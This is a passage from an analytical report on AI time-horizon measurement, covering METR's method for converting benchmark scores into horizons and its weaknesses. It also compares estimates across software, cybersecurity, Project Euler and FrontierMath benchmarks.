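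Saturation also distorts the measured growth rate. When METR analysed similar GPQA data using only overall scores and an assumed slope (β) of 0.6, horizons grew faster than in the analysis with scores for each question, because that slope was too steep for the best models. The METR suite did not have this problem at the time of the study, when β was similar for weak and strong models. Nguyen and Fithian found similar evidence in the 2026 suite, where a model with the same slope for all AI systems predicted held-out results better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

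### Steps rather than minutes

METR's explanation for the video results suggests that difficulty for AI systems grows with the number of steps that depend on one another, and that human time works when it tracks that number. Suppose that a task has n steps, that an agent gets each one right with probability q, and that a single mistake ruins the result. The agent's chance of success is then qⁿ. If the number of steps is proportional to human time, the chance of success on a task of length t is:

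P = 2^(−t/h)

The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that this implies an exponential curve instead of METR's logistic one. The two agree at the horizon, h, but differ on either side of it:

| Task length | Chain of steps | Logistic curve with β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 77% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 23% |

Near the horizon, the chain's curve is as steep as a logistic curve with a β of about 0.96, which is steeper than the METR suite's average of 0.6. Part of the reason is probably that tasks of the same length contain different numbers of critical steps. Agents can also repair some of their mistakes. When Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause, repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4, compared with 2 of 32 by o1.

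This reading fits the video results and the Bun rewrite, where much of the work did not depend on earlier steps. It also suggests that human time should measure difficulty best in fields where people spend most of their time on steps that build on one another.

### Timed tasks outside software

Some evidence suggests that the relationship holds for web research. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces HST-Bench, a benchmark for studying when a small, cheap model can replace a larger one. It contains 753 tasks, 354 on web search and 399 on coding. Most come from existing benchmarks, and they range from questions a person can answer in a few seconds to problems that take up to an hour.

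For most tasks, at least three computer science graduates worked independently with a stopwatch and without AI assistants. The researchers discarded wrong answers and extreme times, then averaged the remaining times. The annotators agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 (1 would mean perfect agreement). The researchers then tested four models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on tasks divided into five groups by length. All four models succeeded less often with each longer group. The smallest model's success rate was 87% of the largest model's on the shortest search tasks, but only 25% of the largest model's on the longest.

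Length may not be the only cause of the decline, because the type of question also changes with length. The shortest search tasks are simple factual questions, almost all of those in the fourth group come from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and all of the longest come from the deliberately hard Humanity's Last Exam. Agents also used more tokens on tasks that take people longer, which is consistent with these tasks having more steps. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found that steps also increased with human time in computer-use tasks, although success followed human time less closely than in the search tasks.

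Unlike METR's contractors, HST-Bench's annotators read each question before starting the stopwatch, arranged their windows in advance and aimed for their best time, so a ten-minute task on HST-Bench would probably take longer than ten minutes on METR's scale. The four models tested belong to one family, so the results cannot provide a doubling time.

### Work without a natural end

METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks it studied mostly leave out the key skills of both. A task can be timed only if it has a beginning, an end and a result that someone can judge separately from other people's work. Much of what nurses and managers do lacks at least one of these.

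A nurse's shift ends at a scheduled hour, however busy it was. Treating the shift's length as human completion time would repeat the mistake of using video length, since a 12-hour shift can consist of many short, separate jobs. A manager's project may have a clear end, but its success depends on the whole team, so evaluators cannot easily attribute the result to the manager's hours.

Evaluators could cut the work into episodes with a clear end, such as assessing a new patient, handing over to the next shift, preparing a staff rota or answering a complaint. Several experienced people could complete each episode with the same case file or simulated patient, and a panel could decide when the result was acceptable. METR's β test could then show whether longer episodes are harder for AI systems. However, separate episodes would leave out the work of connecting them, such as noticing that a patient's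 evening confusion follows from a medication change that morning. If difficulty comes from dependent steps, those connections are a large part of what makes the work hard.

Evaluators can also measure how long a system works before a supervisor has to step in, as METR does for driving. If failures occur at a constant rate and the average time between them is k, the 50% time horizon is k · ln 2, so one intervention every eight hours gives a horizon of about 5.5 hours. This method works for jobs with no natural end, but supervisors must notice mistakes promptly. A nurse may catch a wrong dose within minutes, but the effects of a bad hiring decision may take a year to appear. Evaluators would also have to record how serious each mistake was, or a spelling correction would count as much as a dangerous dose.

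Choosing the reference population would be harder than in software. Timing newcomers would largely measure how long they take to learn about the patients or the team, and timing people already in the job would set a standard that few newcomers could meet. Judges need that knowledge too. When METR's maintainers scored solutions to the internal issues, their scores correlated with one another at 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors.

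In some work, longer tasks may not be harder for AI systems, and the results for office tasks show little relationship between task length and success. For such work, METR suggests measuring how fast AI systems complete tasks or how much more productive they make the people who use them.

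## Estimating time horizons in other domains

In domains where longer tasks are harder, researchers can estimate a time horizon from scores that others have published. METR did this in July 2025 with nine existing benchmarks, choosing ones that had public scores for many leading models and human completion times it could find or estimate. They covered competition mathematics, science questions, programming, computer use, video and robotics. METR compared the results with those on its own suite and with driving records for Tesla cars.

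### From a published score to a horizon

METR's original fit needs a pass or fail for every agent on every task. Most public leaderboards give each model one overall percentage, which cannot determine both the time horizon h and the slope β. METR therefore handled per-task results and overall percentages differently.

Some benchmarks publish scores for individual tasks or for groups of tasks, such as LiveCodeBench's easy, medium and hard problems. For these, METR used maximum likelihood estimation, choosing the h and β that make the observed scores most probable. For benchmarks with only an overall score, METR set β to 0.6, the average on its own suite, and looked for the h at which the curve's average prediction across all tasks equals the published score. The predicted average always rises with h, so this value can be found by repeatedly halving the search range.

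An invented benchmark of three tasks, which take people 5, 20 and 80 minutes, shows how the second method works. If an agent scores 60%, the equation to solve is:

[σ(β · log₂(h/5)) + σ(β · log₂(h/20)) + σ(β · log₂(h/80))] / 3 = 0.60

With β at 0.6, the solution is about 36 minutes. If the agent's true slope were 1.2, its horizon would be about 31 minutes.

| Length slope (β) | 5-minute task | 20-minute task | 80-minute task | Average | 50% time horizon |
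|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 85% | 62% | 33% | 60% | 36 minutes |
| 1.2 | 96% | 68% | 16% | 60% | 31 minutes |

The overall score is the same in both rows, so it cannot show which slope is right. Separate scores for the three task lengths would show this, which is why METR prefers maximum likelihood where it has the data. At a score of 60%, the choice of slope hardly affects the horizon, because the horizon lies between the lengths of actual tasks.

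If the agent scores 95%, the horizon is about 950 minutes with a slope β of 0.6 and about 234 minutes with a slope of 1.2. Both figures depend on the shape of the curve beyond 80 minutes, the length of the longest task. Doubling the slope shortened the horizon by about 75% at this score, compared with about 15% at the lower score.

Small errors in the score also change the horizon far more when the score is close to the maximum. With β at 0.6, two extra percentage points raise the horizon from 36 to 40 minutes for the agent that scores 60%, but from 950 to about 1,780 minutes for the one that scores 95%. On a 50-question benchmark, two points is one question. A horizon many times longer than a benchmark's longest task is therefore best read as longer than the benchmark can measure.

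The same problem arises at scores near zero, so a wrong slope distorts the growth rate as well as the level. On the invented benchmark, a 5% score implies a horizon of about 25 seconds if β is 0.6 and 1.7 minutes if β is 1.2. If models take two years to go from 5% to 95%, their horizon doubles every 2.2 months with β at 0.6 (11.1 doublings) and every 3.4 months with β at 1.2 (7.1 doublings).

METR limited this distortion by calculating each doubling time only over the period when the trend was between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the benchmark's task lengths. On the invented benchmark, with β at 0.6, the horizon falls between 5 and 80 minutes only for scores between about 27% and 73%. Some of the horizons METR reports are still longer than any task in the corresponding benchmark.

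Multiple-choice tests need a further correction because an agent can guess. METR added a term c for the score that guessing alone would earn. In the standard form of this correction, the curve becomes:

p = c + (1 − c) · σ(β · log₂(h/t))

METR set c to 1/n for questions with n options and to zero for questions with free answers. For the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, it used 1/1,000. On a four-option version of the invented benchmark, an agent that scores 70% has the same 36-minute horizon as one that scores 60% on the free-answer version, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.70. Without the correction, its horizon would be about 66 minutes.

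For each domain, METR kept only the models whose horizon exceeded that of every earlier model. It fitted a trend line made of straight segments through them, so the growth rate could change over time.

### Levels and growth rates in early 2025

The table gives METR's results for the best models as of about March 2025. For most benchmarks, METR gives one range for a group of benchmarks instead of a separate figure for each.

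| Domain and data | Source of human times | Level | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research (METR suite) | Timed attempts; about 24 of 170 tasks estimated | About 100 minutes | About 4 months since 2024 |
| Software fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | Annotators' estimates for engineers who know the code | 30 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | Kwa's practice times for job interviews | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
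| Contest mathematics (practice versions of AIME) | Kwa's division of the three-hour exam among its 15 questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | About 3 months |
| Contest mathematics (MATH) | Kwa's times on 28 questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Average of two experts' estimates | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | Length of recorded demonstrations | 40 to 100 times shorter than in the fields above | Similar to the fields above |
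| Web browsing (WebArena) | Recordings of people doing the tasks | About 50 times shorter | Similar to the fields above |
| Driving (Tesla's Full Self-Driving) | Distance converted to time at 30 or 60 miles an hour | – | About 20 months |
| Robot manipulation (RLBench) | Length of demonstrations | – | – |

The study also covered video questions, but METR left them out of the main comparison because video length predicted difficulty too weakly.

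The METR suite is in the middle of the software, mathematics and science benchmarks. METR concluded that neither the suite's horizon of about 100 minutes nor its four-month doubling time was likely to be an outlier. This is reasonable evidence that the original result did not depend on one unusual set of tasks. But all these benchmarks consist of text problems whose answers a program can check, so they share many of the properties that METR selected for.

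Computer use shows that time horizons can differ greatly between fields even when they grow at roughly the same rate. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. At four months per doubling, that is a lag of 21 to 27 months, consistent with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind the other fields.

Doubling times of two to six months cover a wide range of growth rates, from 64-fold a year at two months to fourfold at six. Time horizons in contest mathematics doubled about every three months, or grew about 16-fold a year, while those in driving, at 0.6 doublings a year, grew only about 1.5-fold. METR found exponential or slightly faster growth in every domain it examined and no clear slowdown in any of them, but gaps between domains could still widen very quickly.

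METR suggested that even fields with horizons of seconds to minutes might reach days to weeks within five years. A two-minute horizon has to double about ten times to reach a 40-hour working week. That takes 3.4 years if it doubles every four months and 5.1 years if it doubles every six, so the suggestion follows if horizons in these fields grow as fast as in software. At driving's rate, it would take 17 years.

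### Robustness checks

METR tested its shortcut on benchmarks for which it also had detailed data. On its own suite, horizons calculated from overall scores were always within a factor of two of the originals and usually within 25%. METR thinks most of the difference came from leaving out the weights that the original method gives to families of similar tasks. The agreement is good, but the test was easier than usual because the slope the shortcut assumes, 0.6, is that suite's own average.

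The shortcut was less reliable elsewhere. METR compared overall scores with detailed data for AIME, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, and in each case the trend from overall scores was steeper:

- For AIME, METR thought the likely cause was missing scores for models from early 2024. The two sets of data also came from different sources.
- For LiveCodeBench, the true β was much higher than 0.6, so the shortcut exaggerated the horizon of o4-mini, an OpenAI model with a high overall score. This is the error in the invented benchmark, where a 95% score gave 950 minutes instead of 234.
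- For GPQA, METR blamed the low β of the best models, but this seems incomplete, because assuming too steep a slope should shorten a high scorer's horizon. METR had also removed some models with a β under 0.25 from the detailed trend, which may have flattened it.

These checks matter most for computer use, because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and WebArena. Its finding that AI is improving about as fast at computer use as at software tasks therefore relies on a method that overstated growth in three of four tests. The true doubling time could still be shorter or longer than the estimate, depending on the slopes and scores involved. METR listed getting task-level results for both benchmarks as its first priority for future work.

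### Weaknesses in the data

METR described each result as fairly noisy and relied on the overall pattern. One weakness was that Kwa based the human times for AIME, MATH and LiveCodeBench largely on his own experience. For MATH, he attempted questions without a calculator until he had at least four examples at each of five difficulty levels, and answered 24 of 28 correctly. For AIME, he assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. He then adjusted the times to represent someone who answers about ten of the 15 questions correctly, a strong contestant but not among the very best.

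If these times are all off by the same factor, only the level of the horizon is wrong, but an error in their spread also distorts the growth rate. For LiveCodeBench, he assumed that hard problems take five times as long as easy ones, a difference of 2.3 doublings. If they really take 20 times as long, the difference is 4.3 doublings. The same improvement in scores would then represent nearly twice as many doublings of the horizon, and the estimated doubling time would be a little over half as long. METR warned that the trends are fairly sensitive to the distribution of task lengths.

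The scores also had gaps. LiveCodeBench's leaderboard began with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, although METR thought the larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have scored much better. Leaving out the best early models lowers the start of a trend line and makes growth look faster. Leaderboards also mix results from different scaffolds, so some improvements may reflect better tools rather than better models. Epoch AI's results, which METR used for GPQA, the AIME questions and SWE-bench Verified, avoid this problem because they came from standardised tests.

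The choice of domains limits the conclusions more than any of these errors. Computer use was the only domain with a short horizon, so METR could not say whether such domains generally catch up or stagnate. The date when AI systems can automate AI research, or the wider economy, probably depends on progress in the last skills they acquire. All the data except the driving records also came from benchmarks rather than real work.

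Nguyen and Fithian found that AI difficulty is roughly flat across METR tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, which also complicates comparing doubling times across domains. If other domains have flat stretches at different task lengths, the same improvement could double an agent's horizon several times in one domain and hardly change it in another. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots of AI difficulty against human time with any new time-horizon benchmark.

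### Cybersecurity

Several researchers have since estimated time horizons for offensive cybersecurity, which means finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The METR suite already includes such tasks, but researchers can use a dedicated set to test whether AI progress on them matches progress on the suite as a whole.

Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five benchmarks. The best models of June 2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every five months. A follow-up note, *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), lists several weaknesses: models had one attempt at each task, the human times relied heavily on estimates made with AI assistance, and all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag contests.

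Peters's time horizons may be short largely because of whose solving times he used. He based many of those times on Cybench, a set of contest problems whose human times are those of the first team to solve each one. In reply to a comment on the original post, he agreed that this could be a significant reason why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's. The fastest team may take a fraction of the time a typical professional needs, and several members may work on a problem together.

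According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the safety research firm Lyptus Research reported much longer 50% horizons in 2026, about three hours for both Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. The firm used 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts. It found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

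At Peters's rate of growth, a six-minute time horizon in June 2025 would have grown to about 18 minutes by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 appeared. Lyptus Research's figure is ten times higher. Real acceleration may explain some of the difference, but the two studies used different tasks, human times and test conditions, so comparing their levels provides little evidence about progress.

Token budgets also affect measured time horizons. Agents in the main Lyptus Research test could use two million tokens per task. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, an increase of about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent rate. The researchers thought this meant they were still underestimating the rate of progress. That would follow if newer models gain more from larger budgets than older ones do.

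The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own series of time-horizon estimates for cyber tasks. The tasks cover skills such as reverse engineering and attacking web applications, and AISI timed human experts on more than a third of them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 80% horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, including 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

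AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The February estimate covers the trend since late 2024, and leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI does not know whether they belong to a new, faster trend or are an isolated jump.

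The newest models have also reached the ceiling of AISI's suite. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. It keeps the limit so that models remain comparable, although this understates what the newest ones can do.

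AISI compared its growth rate with METR's by calculating the doubling time of METR's 80% horizons from o1-preview onwards. This was 4.2 months without Claude Mythos Preview and four months with it, close to AISI's own figure of 4.7 months. Because the two suites contain different tasks, the agreement suggests that time horizons are growing at similar rates for software and narrow cyber tasks. Neither suite tests how agents would perform against actively defended networks.

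### Machine learning and Project Euler

*WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates time horizons for WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. The horizons doubled roughly every five months between June 2023 and February 2026, and a single exponential curve fitted the data well. Language models estimated how long the tasks would take humans, using a typical AI researcher as the reference instead of METR's experienced contractors.

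*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) uses recorded human times for mathematics problems. Project Euler is a website that publishes computational mathematics problems, each with a single numerical answer, and records how long after publication each registered user first submits the right answer. The paper analyses 3,840 AI attempts at 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026. It defines each problem's human time as the geometric mean of its five fastest solutions.

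OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 4.3 hours (90% interval of 2.7 to 10.1 hours). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held the record in March 2025 at about five minutes, so the record rose 47-fold in about 345 days. A line through the seven successive record-holders gives a doubling time of about 75 days. Holmes and Schmitt treat this as a description of their data rather than a stable law, because the line rests on only seven points and each horizon is sensitive to the choice of human times. The best models' horizons are also uncertain, since only three or four of the 50 problems took people longer than that.

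The level depends heavily on how many solvers the researchers count:

| Solvers included per problem | Typical human time | GPT-5.4 horizon | Claude Opus 4.6 horizon | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest 1 | 16 minutes | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Fastest 5 | 26 minutes | 4.3 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Fastest 10 | 37 minutes | 7.2 hours | 4.3 hours | 4.0 hours |
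| Fastest 20 | 1.1 hours | 17.9 hours | 8.4 hours | 9.2 hours |
| Fastest 50 | 3.3 hours | 107 hours | 37.5 hours | 44.9 hours |

Basing the human time on 50 solvers instead of one makes the typical problem about 12 times longer, but it makes GPT-5.4's horizon 40 times longer and Claude Opus 4.6's 14 times longer. The choice of human baseline therefore affects the gaps between models as well as the overall level, and could affect the doubling time too. The larger groups probably overstate the human times, because the clock starts when the website publishes a problem and some people begin hours or days later. Very fast solvers probably understate them, because they are only the best of a large pool and some may have used AI tools.

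The software around the model also matters here. GPT-5's horizon was 0.56 hours when it made a single attempt with code tools and 1.44 hours in a more elaborate agent that could break problems down and retry. Holmes and Schmitt caution that the two set-ups differed in several ways, so this was not a controlled comparison.

### Whether the spread has narrowed

Three of these studies include Claude Opus 4.6, so their time horizon estimates can be compared for the same model. The growth rates cover different periods and models, so only their broad range is comparable.

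| Field | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, machine learning and cybersecurity (METR suite) | About 12 hours | 89 days, models since 2024 | Cotra for the horizon; METR for the doubling time |
| Offensive cybersecurity, 291 tasks | About 3 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 | The Decoder |
| Offensive cybersecurity, AISI suite | – | 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026 (80% horizon) | AISI |
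| Computational mathematics, five fastest solvers | 3.4 hours | About 75 days from March 2025 to March 2026 | Holmes and Schmitt |
| Unusual machine learning problems | – | About 5 months from June 2023 to February 2026 | *WeirdML Time Horizons* |

The horizons differ by a factor of about four, as they did among the software, mathematics and science benchmarks of early 2025. Differences in token budgets and human baselines could account for the whole gap. The doubling times run from about two and a half to just under six months, almost the same range as before. On this evidence, the spread among technical text-based fields has not changed noticeably.

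The larger gaps in METR's 2025 table were in computer use, where time horizons were far shorter, and driving, where they grew far more slowly. The newer estimates all come from fields close to the original suite, so they cannot show whether either gap has closed. METR still refers readers of its current time-horizon chart to the 2025 comparison for differences between domains.

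## Competition mathematics and question answering

METR's estimates for early 2025 put the time horizons of AI systems on contest mathematics and science questions close to their horizon on METR's own suite. This gives little support to the common claim that AI systems are far better at contest mathematics and exam questions than at practical work. Any lead in mathematics had to come from faster growth, and the horizon on AIME questions was doubling about every three months.

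### How fast a lead would open

From an equal start, the lead that this growth rate gives mathematics depends on the doubling time for software:

| Doubling time for software | Growth of the software horizon in a year | Lead of mathematics after one year | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (long-run trend) | 3.3-fold | 4.9 times | 24 times |
| 4 months (original suite, since 2024) | 8-fold | 2 times | 4 times |
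| 89 days (January 2026 suite, since 2024) | 17-fold | None | None |

The seven-month doubling time for software averages over models going back to 2019, so comparing it with a recent rate for mathematics exaggerates the lead of mathematics. The four-month doubling time is the fairer comparison. At that rate, software would make up a twofold lead in four months, whereas making up a fivefold lead at the seven-month rate would take 16 months.

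The Project Euler results of 2026 also suggest a modest difference in growth. With a doubling time of 75 days, against 89 for software, mathematics would gain a factor of about 1.7 on software in a year. The horizons themselves are harder to compare, because the mathematics horizon depends on how many solvers are used to set the human time. Holmes and Schmitt's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 give a mathematics horizon three and a half times shorter than its horizon on METR's suite if the human time comes from the five fastest solvers, and three times as long if it comes from the 50 fastest.

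### Human times for contest problems

The estimates for early 2025 depend just as much on whose solving times are used. Kwa, who took AIME four times at school, based most of the human times on his own attempts and rules of thumb.

For MATH, correcting for the questions he got wrong increased his time estimate for a typical problem by only about a sixth. For LiveCodeBench, he assumed that times within each difficulty group ranged from half to twice his usual time, so his estimates for individual problems run from four to 80 minutes. He warned that the times might be wrong if newer versions contain more problems from Codeforces, a contest site whose problems are much harder.

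Such choices can greatly change the estimated length of an AIME question. Kwa allotted each of the exam's 15 questions between about five and 24 minutes. He then divided each time by the chance that his reference contestant, roughly among the top 250 in the United States, would solve the question. He put that chance at 98% for the first question and 10% for the last. The last question therefore counts as taking four hours, which is longer than the whole exam.

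METR acknowledges that using top scorers as the reference would shorten the times. It chose a weaker contestant to roughly match the people who supplied its other human baselines. A stronger solver would also change the growth rate, because the correction lengthens the times for hard questions far more than for easy ones. The table shows the estimated effect for a hypothetical stronger solver who always solves the first question and solves the last one half the time.

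| Reference solver | First question | Last question | Doublings between them | Doubling time of AI horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's contestant | 4.9 minutes | 4 hours | 5.6 | 3 months |
| Stronger solver | 4.8 minutes | 48 minutes | 3.3 | About 5 months |
| No correction for failed attempts | 4.8 minutes | 24 minutes | 2.3 | About 7 months |

The last column assumes that the correction for failed attempts stretches the scale evenly, which is only approximately true. Even so, the three-month doubling time depends heavily on this correction, which METR does not apply to its software tasks. Without it, the doubling time in early 2025 would have been longer for contest mathematics than for software.

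A weaker reference solver would make AI systems look further ahead. Contestants near the top of AIME have usually practised this kind of problem for years. An engineer who last saw contest mathematics at school might need many hours for a question that takes those contestants 20 minutes, or might never solve it. Comparisons with people like this engineer may explain much of the common impression that AI systems are far ahead.

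### Possible causes of a lead

Models may have an advantage because people recall facts and calculate slowly. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest designed to reduce the effect of knowledge on Epoch AI's benchmark of original problems, which range from undergraduate to research level. About 40 strong undergraduates and subject experts worked in eight teams, with internet access, on 23 questions that required less background or suited their specialities. The teams solved 19% on average in four and a half hours, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. The model took five to 20 minutes per problem, whereas participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one. Its performance therefore did not depend entirely on knowing more than the teams did.

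Calculation speed may matter more on Project Euler, where solvers find a mathematical shortcut and then write a program. Holmes and Schmitt give the example of a person who thinks for 30 minutes and programs for two hours. A model that thinks for 45 minutes and programs for 15 would finish 90 minutes sooner, despite being slower at the mathematics.

They raised this possibility because their main result was the reverse of what the mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested. He proposed that an AI system's search for a proof becomes expensive faster than a person's as problems get longer. Holmes and Schmitt tested the relation:

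t_machine = a · t_human^b

Here t_machine is the number of tokens a model generates per correct answer, and Gowers's idea implies that b is greater than 1. For 20 of 25 model configurations, b was below 1. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, so a problem that takes people twice as long takes the model only about 1.6 times as many tokens. The calculation leaves out problems that a model solved less than half the time, so it does not show how token use grows on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

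Evaluators could separate recall from step-by-step work by also estimating a horizon from answers that a model gives without first writing out its reasoning. The model could then use only what it remembers and what it can work out internally. The difference between this horizon and the usual one would show how much the written steps contribute.

According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, language models could at first solve only the easiest problems on AIME and similar contests. They improved rapidly with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. This suggests that the written steps contribute a great deal to contest scores.

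Knowledge seems to matter more on FrontierMath. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other model's runs had solved. Sixteen runs of ChatGPT Agent, the only system compared that had web search, solved 14 such problems. Access to the literature added more than repeated attempts at reasoning did. The line between recall and reasoning may also be moving. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, that the model can solve problems in fewer written steps. A horizon measured without written reasoning would therefore include work that older models had to write down.

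Contest questions also contain everything the solver needs, unlike the issues in an unfamiliar codebase that slowed METR's contractors. This helps explain why mathematics is easier than most real software work, but it explains less of any lead mathematics has over METR's suite, because METR designed its tasks to need little context.

Another possible cause is that errors in mathematics do not spread through an environment, though they do accumulate within an argument. Holmes and Schmitt sorted the Project Euler problems into six groups by how long they take humans and found that success fell roughly exponentially with length, as it would if solving a problem took a chain of steps and any mistake caused failure. The fit was good for most models, with a median R² of 0.92 (1 would be perfect). They treat this as weak support for the explanation, because many Project Euler problems depend on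 one insight instead of a long chain of steps.

A mistake can do more lasting damage in a software project than on FrontierMath. FrontierMath's Python tool keeps nothing from one call to the next, so a faulty calculation leaves nothing to repair, whereas an agent that damages a project's configuration file has to notice and fix it. This seems a plausible advantage for mathematics, but none of these results isolates its size.

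Two other proposed causes are that programs can check the answers, so developers can train models on similar problems, and that the tasks require no vision. METR's suite shares both properties, so they cannot explain a lead over it, but they could explain a lead over other kinds of work. In his note for METR, Kwa names poor perception as one reason horizons for visual computer use were so much shorter.

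### FrontierMath and saturation

FrontierMath has longer problems than school contests do. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take several days. Tier 4 contains the 43 most difficult problems. A model may reason and run Python code, then submits a short function that returns its answer for automatic checking.

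Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose quickly. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). Claude Fable 5 reached 88% (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*), and OpenAI reports 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. On 12 September, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem unsolved by any AI system, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to a Chinese news report (量子位, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026).

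In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven more. The scores of GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro come from the earlier version, so comparing 38% with 88% exaggerates the improvement.

OpenAI's access to FrontierMath is a weaker objection. The company funded the benchmark and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 but 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce.

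Converting these scores into time horizons gives implausible results. The table assumes that every Tier 4 problem takes a specialist 16 hours and that the length slope (β) is 0.6, as on METR's suite.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Implied 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (old version) | Under 10% | Under 1.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | About 50 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | About 160 hours |
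| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | About 1,100 hours |

On these figures, the best horizon would have doubled nearly ten times in the months between Claude Opus 4.5's score and GPT-6 Astra's. No other data on mathematics or software suggests growth that fast.

The calculation extrapolates far beyond the length of any problem in the set, and both the 16 hours and the slope are guesses. At high scores, the result is also extremely sensitive to a single problem. GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to missing one of 41 private problems, and a second miss would cut its horizon to about 500 hours. The contest between teams doesn't supply better times. Its participants spent about five person-hours per correct answer, but most of the problems went unsolved, so the figure applies only to the easier ones.

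Question-answering benchmarks have reached a similar limit. The best models' performance on GPQA Diamond was only weakly related to how long the questions take humans, and GPT-6 Astra now answers 96% of them correctly. Humanity's Last Exam still separates models. GPT-6 Astra scored 57% on it with tools, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the old recipe for reasoning benchmarks obsolete. That recipe was a text-only task that takes experts several hours, has an easily graded answer, and is done better by experts than by AI systems.

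### Open problems

Benchmark developers can use problems that no one has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures, all posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős and all open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing such problems, chose conjectures that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

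GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, after 15 and 16 hours of work. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and still fail to express it in Lean. GPT-6 Astra resolved five with further attempts and larger budgets, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

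These problems do not produce a time horizon, because nobody had solved them and so they have no human completion time. A problem's age is a poor substitute, since an old problem may have received thousands of hours of work or almost none. One of the five, which Erdős posed in 1931, remained open despite decades of attention. But Bloom notes that many of the Erdős problems that AI systems had solved earlier were obscure and forgotten by mathematicians, and their solutions were simple variations on known techniques.

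If mathematicians recorded how long they worked on each problem, survival analysis could use failed attempts, but no one knows whether those times would predict which problems a model can solve. GPT-6 Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others. Its 3% score therefore does not mean it has a 3% chance on each problem, because some feature of the problems separates those it can solve from the rest.

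Announcements of solved problems are even harder to interpret because they omit failures. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens for ten such solutions would cost roughly $2,000. An OpenAI researcher acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but said it had not spent much on each.

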